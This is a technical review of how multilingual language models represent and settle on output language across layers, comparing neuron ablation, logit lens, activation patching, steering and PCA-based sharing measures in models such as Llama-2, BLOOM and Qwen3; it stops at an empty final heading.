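Armstrong and colleagues measured the largest damage. They zeroed the 2% of neurons in Mistral-7B with the strongest preference for Chinese over English, Spanish and computer code. The loss on Chinese text rose by 8.58 nats per token more than it did when random neurons were zeroed, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a further factor of about 5,000. The loss on English barely changed.

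These experiments changed neurons in many layers at once, so they don't show which layers matter most. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead removed a language's top two features from one layer at a time. The loss rose much more for that language than for others, and the increase varied considerably between layers.

### What a layer's count leaves out

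A high count of language-specific neurons is good evidence that a layer's feed-forward part treats languages differently, but it doesn't show how much those neurons matter. Armstrong and colleagues found that 1.14% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B strongly preferred one of the four kinds of text, compared with 0.84% in Mistral-7B. Yet switching off the 0.5% of neurons most tied to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 0.57 nats in Qwen and 6.09 in Mistral. *CRANE* (2026) avoids this problem by defining language-specific neurons by how much damage changing them does, rather than how often they fire.

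A low count is harder to interpret, because many weak preferences can add up to a clear signal. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that each fire on 52% of French tokens and 48% of English ones. None would qualify as language-specific. But about 520 would fire on a typical French token and 480 on an English one, and if they fire independently, a probe that only counts how many fire would tell the two languages apart about 90% of the time.

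Armstrong and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which of four subject areas a school or university question came from more than 85% of the time, although none of the 939,008 neurons responded with strong selectivity to any of them. Language may be spread across neurons in the same way in layers with few selective neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that language-specific neurons are numerous and occur throughout the model, and that no single one controls the output language.

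A layer gets language information from its feed-forward neurons, but also from earlier layers and, through attention, from earlier tokens. This may be why Riemenschneider and Frank's single-token probes improved over the early layers of BLOOM-7.1B, even though the entropy method selected no neurons in the first four.

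## At what depth is the language of the output settled?

Experiments that copy hidden states from one prompt into another suggest that the language of Llama-2-7B's next word is settled about 40% of the way through its layers. When Llama-2's hidden states are decoded layer by layer, however, words in the required language become dominant only near the end. These results are compatible, because a hidden state can record that the answer should be in Chinese long before it resembles any Chinese word. A count of language-specific neurons doesn't show when the output language is settled.

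### How the logit lens works

The logit lens applies the output layer to an intermediate hidden state h. If u_t is the output layer's vector for token t, the lens gives that token this probability:

P(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h)

The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

Wendler and colleagues prompt a model for the Chinese translation of "fleur". In a simplified version of this task, hidden states have only three numbers and the vocabulary has only two words, "flower" with the vector (3, −1, 0) and 花 with the vector (2, 2, 0). The first number represents the concept of a flower, and the second is negative for English and positive for Chinese.

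A middle-layer hidden state of (2, 0, 5) gives "flower" a score of 6 and 花 a score of 4, or probabilities of 88% and 12%. The second number, which represents language, is 0 and so favors neither word. "Flower" ranks first only because its vector has a larger concept part. If later layers change the hidden state to (2, 2, 5), the scores become 4 and 8, and the probability of 花 rises to 98%.

The third number affects neither score, because both words have a zero in that position. But it could encode that the answer should be in Chinese, and a later layer could use it to raise the second number. The lens would then show a switch from English to Chinese at that later layer, even though the model had settled the language earlier.

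### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues based the claim that English surfaces in the middle layers on three tasks, which they gave to all three sizes of Llama-2. The model had to translate a word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill in the missing word in a Chinese sentence. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could read each version's probability directly. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian.

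In the translation and missing-word tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply and fell again, while Chinese grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers. For translation into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B into three phases:

| Layers | Normalised depth | Entropy of the predictions | Token energy | Leading language |
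|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 50% | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the vocabulary's token vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. A low value means most of the hidden state lies in directions that hardly affect the model's next-token scores.

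This fits Wendler and colleagues' view that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words, not with an English translation. They attribute the closeness to the amount of English in the training data. In their account, the first phase combines tokens into larger units of meaning, and the third turns a concept into a word of the target language. They also suggest that the middle layers store information about the target language in directions the lens can't show.

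The pattern has exceptions. When Llama-2 repeated Chinese words, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect the model's vocabulary is the cause, since all their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French ones, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. But in Estonian, the repeated word also became more probable than the English one in the intermediate layers, although only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token. The vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

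### BLOOM and Qwen3

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, applied the lens to whole answers instead of single words. For every position in an answer, they took the top-ranked token at each layer. They joined these tokens into words and estimated the language of each word with an automatic detector based on character patterns. They also averaged the hidden states of each prompt and measured the cosine similarity between English prompts and their translations. The prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

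In BLOOM-7.1B, English never led, and its probability stayed below 0.1 throughout. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had probabilities between 0.4 and 1 in the first ten layers, with Spanish and French slightly lower but still above English. The probabilities of all five languages fell in the middle layers and rose strongly after layer 20 of 30. The similarity between English and the other languages was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, then fell in layers 24 to 30, reaching 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi.

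The high early probabilities don't show that BLOOM settles the output language in its first ten layers. Early hidden states may still resemble the tokens the model has just read, and a character-based detector can recognise Arabic or Hindi script even in a meaningless string. The variation was also wide, which Tamo and colleagues take as a sign that the intermediate layers mix features of several languages.

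Qwen3-32B looks more like Llama-2. English led from the early layers whatever the prompt language, and the target languages overtook it only after layer 55 of 64 (86% of the way through). Between layers 6 and 55, the similarity to English was about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi, and it fell only slightly afterwards. In Qwen3-8B, English dominated most layers. French was the only one of the five target languages to recover, and only partially, after layer 25 of 36.

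The similarity figures have no baseline from unrelated prompts, so a value of 0.99 may be weak evidence of shared meaning. Qwen3-32B often answered in English, which is a simpler explanation for the English words in its layers than a hidden English stage. When the whole prompt was in Spanish, only 0.3% of its MMLU answers were in Spanish, and when it was in French, only 0.9% were in French. For those two languages, the English in the last layers is just the output. The switch after layer 55 presumably comes mostly from Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, where the model responded to correctly addressed prompts in the right language 48% to 69% of the time.

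Across the five languages, Qwen3-32B answered in the language of the question 34% of the time when the whole prompt was in that language. When only the question was in that language and the instructions were in English, the rate fell to 8%, though the model got more questions right. With these mixed prompts, the lens did not show the target language re-emerging in the later layers.

### Tuning only the last layers

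Tamo and colleagues reasoned that if the last layers control the output language, training only those layers should correct it. They took 2,500 business questions from MMLU in the five languages, added worked reasoning in each question's language, and trained on 80% of them. They trained only the last layer of BLOOM-7.1B. For Qwen3-32B, the main text says they trained the last two layers, but the appendix lists three as the best setting.

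They then tested the models on other MMLU subjects, with English instructions and questions in the five languages:

| Layers trained | Qwen3-32B: right language | Qwen3-32B: right answer | BLOOM-7.1B: right language | BLOOM-7.1B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 99.9% | 33.7% |
| Last one to three | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 21.1% |
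| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

Training only the last layers made the models answer in the right language about as often as training the whole model did, and Qwen's accuracy was nearly as high. Results on school mathematics and reading comprehension were similar. Across the six combinations of test and prompt type, both models answered in the right language more than 98% of the time, except for Qwen on reading comprehension with distracting English text (97.6%). BLOOM's accuracy on MMLU is less informative, because guessing among four options would give 25%.

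The experiment shows that changing the last layers is enough to change the output language, but not that the output language was settled there before this training. The trained layers may have learned to respond to language information that earlier layers already supplied. Probes find plenty of this information in the middle layers of Qwen models.

The comparison with random layers is also weaker than it looks, because those runs may have failed from unstable training rather than because the layers have nothing to do with language. An accuracy of 1.7% is far below guessing, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. Some runs that trained only the last layers collapsed too. After five rounds of training on its last four layers, Qwen3-32B answered 2% of questions correctly and used the right language 45% of the time, while training the last five layers for four rounds gave 74% and 100%.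 A block of adjacent middle layers, with the training adjusted until it was stable, would have been a fairer comparison.

As further evidence, Tamo and colleagues report that the similarity between languages in the middle layers stayed virtually the same after training. This was inevitable because they had frozen those layers, and a model computes its layers in order, so changing the last layer can't affect how earlier ones represent the same prompt.

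### Changing the language signal at one depth

Researchers can also edit the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, did this in the final layers. They ran parallel sentences in two languages through a model and found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. Because the sentences had the same meaning, the researchers expected this direction to separate the languages. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a sentence's position along it identified the language 95% to 99% of the time.

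They then edited each hidden state h by a chosen strength s:

h′ = h − s (h · v) v

A strength of 1 removes everything along the language direction. The test used 1,000 English passages from TED talks. The second half of each was translated, which made the model likely to continue in the other language. The difference between its next-token probabilities and those for the all-English passage was measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

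The edit reduced the divergence by 42% for Chinese (from 8.94 to 5.19), 30% for Russian and 8% for Spanish, but did not reduce it for Hindi. Goncharov and colleagues also mapped the languages in Llama-3.2-1B, but they tabulate steering results only for Qwen.

The best strengths listed are −2.9 for Chinese, −2.2 for Russian and −1.4 for Spanish. With these negative values, the formula as written enlarges the language component instead of removing it. If the minus sign just reflects a different convention in the code, the edit did more than remove the component; it continued past zero, towards the English side.

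The edit also doesn't show which layer determines the output language. Goncharov and colleagues picked the final layers because the languages formed the tightest clusters there, and they didn't systematically test other layers. Near the end of a model, changing the hidden state changes the scores of the output words almost directly. In the toy example, raising the second number at the last layer would produce 花 regardless of the third number.

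Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, tested many layers, using individual dimensions of the hidden state. For each target language, they averaged the hidden states of only 50 sentences and found the 400 dimensions (about 10% of the width of Llama-2-7B) that differed most between a middle layer and the last one. In a second version, they instead compared the last-layer averages of the target language and English.

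They then asked the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. They overwrote the 400 dimensions at a single layer with the target language's last-layer averages, multiplied by a strength α. Llama-2-7B answered in the intended language 91% of the time with the first version and 93% with the second, averaged over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. In the same test, methods that change language-specific neurons reached 61% and 72%.

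These dimensions aren't purely markers of one language. Two random sets of 400 dimensions out of 4,096 would share about 39, but the French and Japanese sets shared 88, and the Chinese and Japanese sets shared 193. The first version compares two layers, so it may also pick up dimensions that grow towards the end of the model in any language.

The layer that worked best varied considerably:

| Model | Layers | Best layer, middle against last | Best layer, target language against English |
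|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 19 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 21 | 27 |
| Aya-23-8B | 32 | 29 | 27 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer to edit moved from 21 to 27 only because the researchers selected the dimensions differently. The model was the same, so the depth at which it settles on a language can't have changed. In Llama-2-7B, editing most intermediate layers gave a success rate above 60% with a suitable strength (α). Later layers needed a larger α because hidden states grow in magnitude with depth. Translations tended to be better after earlier edits, possibly because more layers remained to work out a fluent sentence in the new language.

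We would expect this wide range, since an edit at layer 15 is still present at layer 25 unless later layers cancel it. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues for a narrower range, on the grounds that small edits steer reliably only where a layer balances what languages share with what separates them. That may be a good rule for choosing a layer to edit, but the most convenient layer for steering need not be the one where the output language is settled.

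*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) edited sparse-autoencoder features for the target language in Gemma-3-12B, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test. Editing layer 6 raised accuracy the most, by 13.9 percentage points, and editing the final layer raised it by 13.4. The test didn't measure the output language, but the gains were almost equal at opposite ends of the model, so they don't identify one place where it processes language.

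### Copying hidden states between prompts

Activation patching is better for finding the layer at which information appears. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied state contained something that the remaining layers used.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, chose prompts that differed in both language and concept. For example, the first asked Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. The most likely answer depended on the layer (numbered from 0):

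| Layer copied | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | "limone" | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | "libro" | book | Italian |

Up to layer 11, copying the state had no effect on the answer. From layer 12, it changed the answer's language to Italian but did not yet change the concept to "book". Around layer 16, the concept began to transfer too. The last token therefore receives the output language before the concept.

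Copying at layer 11 fails because the last token can still pick up the language from the rest of the second prompt, which Dumas and colleagues left untouched. By layer 12 the last token has apparently finished picking it up. In support of this, accuracy didn't fall when they copied states at layers 0 to 11 from prompts that paired random words in random languages, so the last token held nothing specific to the translation before layer 12. The language information reaches the position that predicts the answer at layer 12, but the rest of the prompt may well have held it earlier, since the examples there contain Chinese words.

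In the same model, the logit lens showed Chinese words becoming the top predictions only in the last five layers, about 15 layers after the language had been settled. Swapping the last token's hidden state at layer 12 changed the language of the answer, so the late switch must depend largely on a signal that the token has carried since that layer. Layers 12 to 16 also fall within the range (layers 11 to 20) where the clouds of hidden states for different languages have the most similar shapes. Llama-2-7B thus settles the language of its answer in layers that many accounts describe as shared between languages.

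In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues changed the concept but not the language. They copied the hidden states of the word to be translated, instead of those of the last token, from a given layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model translated the new word into the original target language, giving the Chinese word for "book".

They also replaced the copied state with an average over five prompts that expressed the same concept in different languages. If a state is roughly a concept vector plus a language vector, averaging keeps the concept and blends only the languages:

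(1/5) Σ (concept + language_k) = concept + (1/5) Σ language_k

Averaging across languages made the correct translation more likely, though the average should have been muddled if the concept and its language were inseparable. Averaging over five prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the improvement came from combining languages rather than just prompts. This is good evidence that later layers can use the concept separately from its language, at least for the simple, picturable nouns in the test.

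The average also helped in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B, but the stage where only the language changes was smaller in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5. In those three models, the language and the concept probably reach the last token at more similar depths, so the clear order in Llama-2-7B is not a general rule.

### Facts and whole sentences

The order also depends on the task. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) copied last-token states from English prompts into prompts in other languages, using XGLM-7.5B and EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. If the English prompt asked for the capital of France and the Spanish prompt asked for France's official language, copying a middle-layer state would often make the model name the capital, but in Spanish. The copied state contained the relation "capital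 of" but not the output language.

In somewhat later layers, copying the state also carried over English, while the model still took the country from the other prompt. The language arrived just before the model retrieved the answer. The relation therefore comes before the language, which Fierro and colleagues present as the opposite of what Dumas and colleagues found. More importantly, though, both studies found that the language reaches the last token before the specific answer does. In a translation prompt, naming the output language is part of the relation, so we shouldn't expect a separate, earlier stage for the relation.

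*Language Defaults Before Content* extended patching to whole sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, Qian and Scherrer copied the last token's state from a prompt the model translated well into one it translated badly. When the good prompt asked for English, copying its state at around layers 15 to 17 switched the output to English, with 68% to 94% of the translations in that language. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well at layers 15 and 16, so at these layers the copied state supplied the output language rather than the sentence's content.

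The content appeared at layer 17. In a reading-comprehension test, copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions never gave more than about 26%, which is close to guessing. The stages came in the same order in two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A specific language other than English was settled much later in Gemma, around layer 24, or 71% of the way through. Llama-2-7B could switch to Italian at 38%. The difference may come from the models, but the tests also differ. Dumas and colleagues looked only at the first token of the answer, whereas Qian and Scherrer let the model write a full translation after changing a single position in the prompt. For each new word, the model could then draw on the rest of the prompt, which still named the original language.

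That could also explain their result for closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish. In the later layers, a sparse autoencoder clearly separated these languages at the last token of the prompt, but interventions at that token didn't change which one the model wrote. The model's choice of language may have depended on other tokens in the prompt.

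## Why do methods disagree about the middle layers?

In Llama-2-7B, activation patching and the logit lens place the choice of output language about 15 layers apart because they measure different things. Most disagreements are harder to explain because the studies also differ in their models, languages and prompts. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by applying several methods to the same models. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut compared three ways of estimating which language a hidden state belongs to in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, and Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of cross-lingual sharing. In both studies, changing the method could reverse the conclusion about a layer.

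### Three estimates from one hidden state

Each of the three estimators takes a hidden state and gives every candidate language a probability. For the logit lens, Bayazit and colleagues applied the output layer to an intermediate hidden state, generated a short continuation from it, and ran an automatic language detector on that continuation.

The tuned lens adds a step. Intermediate hidden states may not be in the form that the output layer expects, so the researchers trained a correction for each layer j that turns a hidden state h into a guess at the final one:

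ĥ = A_j h + b_j

They learned the matrix A_j and the vector b_j from web text in 27 languages, then applied the output layer to ĥ.

The Gaussian mixture doesn't use the output layer at all. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, introduced it to test whether one language dominates the others inside a model. They pooled the hidden states of all languages and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions of greatest variance. They kept as many directions as they needed to hold 98% of the variance, and described each language in this smaller space by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean and covariance. The probability of language A for a reduced hidden state z is:

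P(A | z) = N(z; μ_A, K_A) / Σ_B N(z; μ_B, K_B)

Here N is the height of a language's Gaussian at z, and the sum runs over all candidate languages. Suppose z is a single number and there are two candidates, French with a mean of 2 and English with a mean of 0, both with a variance of 1. At z = 1.5, the French curve is 2.7 times as high as the English one, so French gets a probability of 73%.

### More English through the output layer

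Bayazit and colleagues ran the estimators on 882 exam questions in ten languages. None of the questions were in English, but the estimators could still assign probability to it. The logit lens gave English much more probability than the mixture did, while the mixture favoured the language of the question. The gap was widest between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, particularly in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The mixture also showed languages blending earlier in the network, whereas the estimates from the output layer mostly changed late.

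The tuned lens also gave more weight to the question's language, but it may do so by predicting the answer. In the earlier toy example of translating "fleur" into Chinese, the third number of the hidden state recorded that the answer should be in Chinese but had no effect on the word scores. A tuned lens could learn that this number predicts a later rise in the second number, and would then return 花 where the ordinary lens returns "flower". Neither result would be wrong, because the hidden state would be closer to the English word and also contain the information that the answer will be in Chinese.

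The stronger English signal found with the logit lens may be real, even though the mixture shows a weaker one. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also found with the logit lens that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They report that steering works better with vectors computed from English text, which is causal evidence that neither a lens nor a mixture can provide.

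The pattern of the mixture's results across layers differed between models. The table describes four of these models, in order of accuracy on a multilingual exam that Bayazit and colleagues used as a rough guide to multilingual ability. OLMo-2 is a mainly English model, while Aya-23 and Apertus had more multilingual training.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Probability of the leading language | Leading language when it isn't the text's own |
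|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | Falls sharply near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | English or another language |
| OLMo-2-7B | 34% | High in nearly every layer | Confident mismatches are rare |
| Aya-23-8B | 40% | Falls sharply near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | Often English, in a limited run of layers |
| Apertus-8B | 53% | Low until the late layers | Almost always a language other than English |

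Bayazit and colleagues interpret the low values as a sign that languages mix, and OLMo-2's high values as a sign that it keeps languages in separate regions. Multilingual ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-2 and OLMo-2 are the two weakest models here yet have very different profiles.

The subject of the questions made little difference to any estimator. Instruction tuning also had only a small effect, although the researchers expected it to push models towards English because its data is often less multilingual.

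The disagreement also persists through training. Bayazit and colleagues compared the mixture with the logit lens at ten points in the training of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, from 210 billion tokens to about 4 trillion. Agreement on the leading language stayed low throughout, especially in Apertus. In OLMo-2, the mixture was confident from the first checkpoint, while the lens became more confident over the first 20% to 30% of training. In Apertus, both changed abruptly between 20% and 40% of training, and afterwards gave the leading language a probability of about 0.9 in the late layers. The two methods can therefore both be confident and still tend to name different languages.

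This comparison can't show which estimator is right, because nobody knows the true "latent language" of a hidden state. Holmström and colleagues tested their measures against an observable result, how well a model performs in other languages after learning a task in English.

### Four measures of sharing

Holmström and colleagues studied 21 models from five families: BLOOM, XGLM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. Two of their measures compare averaged hidden states for parallel sentences.

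Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar sentences' hidden states are to each other within each language, then compares the pattern across languages. If French sentences 3 and 7 have similar hidden states and their English translations do too, the score rises. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each hidden-state dimension's values on French sentences with its values on the English translations, then averages the absolute correlations over all dimensions.

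CKA and ANC both subtract each language's mean. If every French vector moved 100 units in the same direction, neither score would change, but a probe would identify French more easily. The scores therefore measure whether languages arrange the same meanings in the same way, and they can be high even when the language signal is strong.

The other two measures use individual tokens, 10,000 per language. Dominance per token (λ) is the proportion of tokens to which the Gaussian mixture assigns a higher probability under another language than under their own.

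Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO) combines two proportions:

ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

B is the proportion of a language's tokens whose five nearest neighbours include tokens from at least three other languages. R is the proportion of other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of the language's tokens. With 10,000 tokens, R is probably close to 1, so an ILO of 0.44 means that roughly 28% of the language's tokens have neighbours from at least three other languages.

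Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) developed ILO in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* after plotting translated sentences in 31 languages. In Aya Expanse 8B, languages formed separate clusters at layers 0 and 32, but many overlapped at layer 16. The overlapping languages were mainly well-resourced, and some sentences remained outside the overlap.

### Three patterns of sharing

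The table gives Holmström and colleagues' results for six models. The λ and ILO values are the highest across layers, and the CKA and ANC values are averages across layers. "Directions" is the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the variance at the layer where sharing peaks.

| Model | λ | ILO | CKA | ANC | Directions | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 20 | 1,024 |
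| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2 | 2,048 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 3,477 | 4,096 |

BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 show "concentrated sharing", with a high λ, a fairly high ILO and nearly all the variance in two directions. The mainly English OPT models show minimal sharing, with low scores on both token-level measures.

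λ does not detect the distributed sharing in XGLM. XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B both have a λ of 0.03, but XGLM-4.5B's ILO of 0.44 is slightly higher than BLOOM-7.1B's. Both scores use the same sample of tokens, so the difference must come from how each score is calculated.

Averaging also affected λ, which fell to zero in every layer of every BLOOM model when Holmström and colleagues computed it from averaged sentences instead of tokens. A researcher using only averaged sentences would have concluded that BLOOM represents its languages separately.

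### Two directions with nearly all the variance

Much of the disagreement comes from anisotropy, the crowding of hidden states into a narrow cone. This can happen when all hidden states share a large component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second numbers are opposites. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), changes the similarity to −1.

Real models can be just as extreme. Holmström and colleagues found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between randomly chosen hidden states at the layers where sharing peaks. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for several Qwen models, and corrects for this by subtracting the random average μ from each cosine and dividing the result by 1 − μ. With μ = 0.90, a cosine of 0.95 between translations becomes 0.5.

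λ fails when hidden states share a component and a few directions also hold almost all the variance. The shared component alone doesn't explain the failure. In OPT-6.7B, random hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.99, yet their variance is spread out enough that PCA needs 3,477 directions.

Suppose half the tokens are French and half are English. Two directions unrelated to language have variances of 6,000 and 3,000. In a third direction, French tokens average +3 and English tokens −3, with a variance of 1 around each average, so the total variance is 10. Another 90 directions have a variance of 1 each. The top two directions then hold 98.9% of the variance, so the 98% rule keeps only those two.

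If we keep only the top two directions of the hidden states, we can't tell French from English, and we would call the layer completely shared. If we instead remove those two directions from the same hidden states, the sign of the third number identifies the language 99.9% of the time.

Holmström and colleagues ran this test on real models. At each layer, they trained one linear probe on the full hidden state, another on the directions that PCA kept, and a third on those it discarded.

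In the layers where λ was high, the probe on the retained directions was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe on the discarded directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. This happened in layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B, in 19 to 23 consecutive layers of each Qwen3 model, and in layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B. In XGLM and OPT, the retained directions were nearly as informative as the full hidden state. The probe on the full state was at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model.

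If two other directions grow much larger in the middle layers, PCA will stop selecting the language directions even if the language signal stays the same. A few tokens with extreme values could be enough to cause this, because variance is very sensitive to outliers. Language identity therefore may not have moved, although the paper describes it as "relocated" to the discarded directions.

If two directions without language information hold 98% of the variance, language can account for at most 2%, so the high λ does reflect that language is not prominent by that standard. But a probe can still identify the languages almost perfectly, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has merged them.

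ILO largely avoids this problem, probably because it compares tokens that are already close together. Among 100,000 tokens, many will have nearly the same values in the two largest directions, so which tokens are nearest also depends on the other directions. Subtracting the overall mean first changed ILO by only 0.010 at most. Its high values in Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are therefore better evidence that language is less prominent, though still recoverable, in those models' middle layers.

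*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also provides evidence for some sharing, without relying on PCA. It breaks a model's computations into sparse features and finds that languages converge in the middle layers.

### What the mixtures measured

The retained directions in Qwen3-8B contain almost no language information, which makes its λ of 0.90 easier to interpret. With ten languages, a random guess is also wrong 90% of the time.

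By contrast, XGLM-4.5B's λ of 0.03 comes from a mixture that used up to about 1,700 directions, enough to favour the right language for 97% of tokens. Like a successful probe, this shows that language is recoverable. The ILO of 0.44 shows that many tokens also have close neighbours in several other languages, which is compatible with language being recoverable.

A similar problem affects the original study. Shani and Basirat fitted mixtures for nine languages in BLOOM-1.7B and in mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that covers 61 languages. In layers 5 to 18 of BLOOM and 3 to 14 of mGPT, each language's average probability on text in the other languages was about 0.1. They conclude from this that no single language dominates and that the middle layers are shared.

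But if the nine languages in a mixture were indistinguishable, each would receive 1/9, or about 0.11. The scores in both models are close to that, and Holmström and colleagues found that PCA keeps only two directions at the peak layer of BLOOM-1.7B. English could therefore still have a special role in the directions that PCA discarded.

Shani and Basirat also report that the mixture assigned most tokens in these middle layers to the correct language, which would count against this explanation. However, their figures look more like totals for all 24 layers. In BLOOM, the mixture assigned 41% to 42% of Arabic, Spanish, Indonesian and Portuguese tokens to the correct language, and 10 of the 24 layers (42%) lie outside the middle range. The mixture may well have classified almost all of these tokens correctly in those ten layers and almost none in the other 14, where it mostly assigned them to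 French or Hindi.

Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, also studied BLOOM-1.7B, but found that the usable information about language identity rose with depth instead of dipping in the middle. He trained small non-linear classifiers to identify the language of each token. Before training them, he reduced the hidden states to the directions that hold 95% of the variance, so the classifiers may also have lacked the relevant directions in some layers. That possibility makes the profile hard to trust, but doesn't explain why it rises.

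The mixtures in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* use the same 98% rule. If the rule kept only a few directions, we would expect Apertus's low probabilities in the early and middle layers. We would also expect its preference for languages other than English, because with 11 candidates, an arbitrary wrong choice would be English only one time in ten.

OLMo-2 could have the opposite problem. If PCA kept thousands of directions, as it did for OPT, tiny differences would add up. If each of 2,000 directions raised the odds of one language by 1%, the combined odds would be about 440 million to one. A probability near 1 would then show that language is recoverable, but not that it is prominent. The simplest way to check both explanations would be to look at how many directions PCA kept in each model, which the paper doesn't list. Until someone checks, the mixture's evidence for early mixing is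 fairly weak.

### Different peaks in the same model

The four measures also disagree about which layer shares the most. Holmström and colleagues list the layer where each one peaks, counting from 0 at the embeddings:

| Model | Layers | ILO | λ | CKA | ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 30 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| XGLM-7.5B | 32 | 17 | no real peak | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18 | 14 | 34 | 11 |
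| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 10 | 10 | 34 | 10 |

In BLOOM-7.1B, all four peaks fall within layers 14 to 22, where Zhang and colleagues found the smallest subspace distances. This strengthens the case for that band, which previously rested on λ. In Qwen3-8B, the most shared layer could be anywhere from layer 11 to layer 34, depending on the measure.

Switching from λ to ILO also changes the comparison between families. Languages seemed to converge earlier in Qwen3 than in BLOOM when measured by λ. ILO peaks 31% to 60% of the way through the Qwen3 models and 50% to 63% of the way through the BLOOM models, so the ranges now overlap considerably.

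CKA is the least consistent of the four. Holmström and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the component that all hidden states share, but their formula for CKA removes any such component by subtracting the mean. The cause is more likely CKA's weighting, which in effect multiplies the variances of the directions being compared. In the French and English example, the variance within each language is 6,000 in the largest direction and 1 in the language direction, so the largest direction would count 36 million times as much.

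Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, found that centered kernel alignment (CKA) can miss similarity between languages. They trained three versions of a small multilingual model that differed only in how their layers rescale hidden states. In one version, CKA between languages fell to almost zero from layer 6 to layer 12. Yet after training on a task in English, this version was 72% accurate on the same task in French, as were the other two. In the layers where CKA was near zero, more than half of the English sentences were still closest to their own French translation out of 10,000 candidates. Del and Fishel proposed average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) as a replacement for CKA.

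### Does sharing predict transfer?

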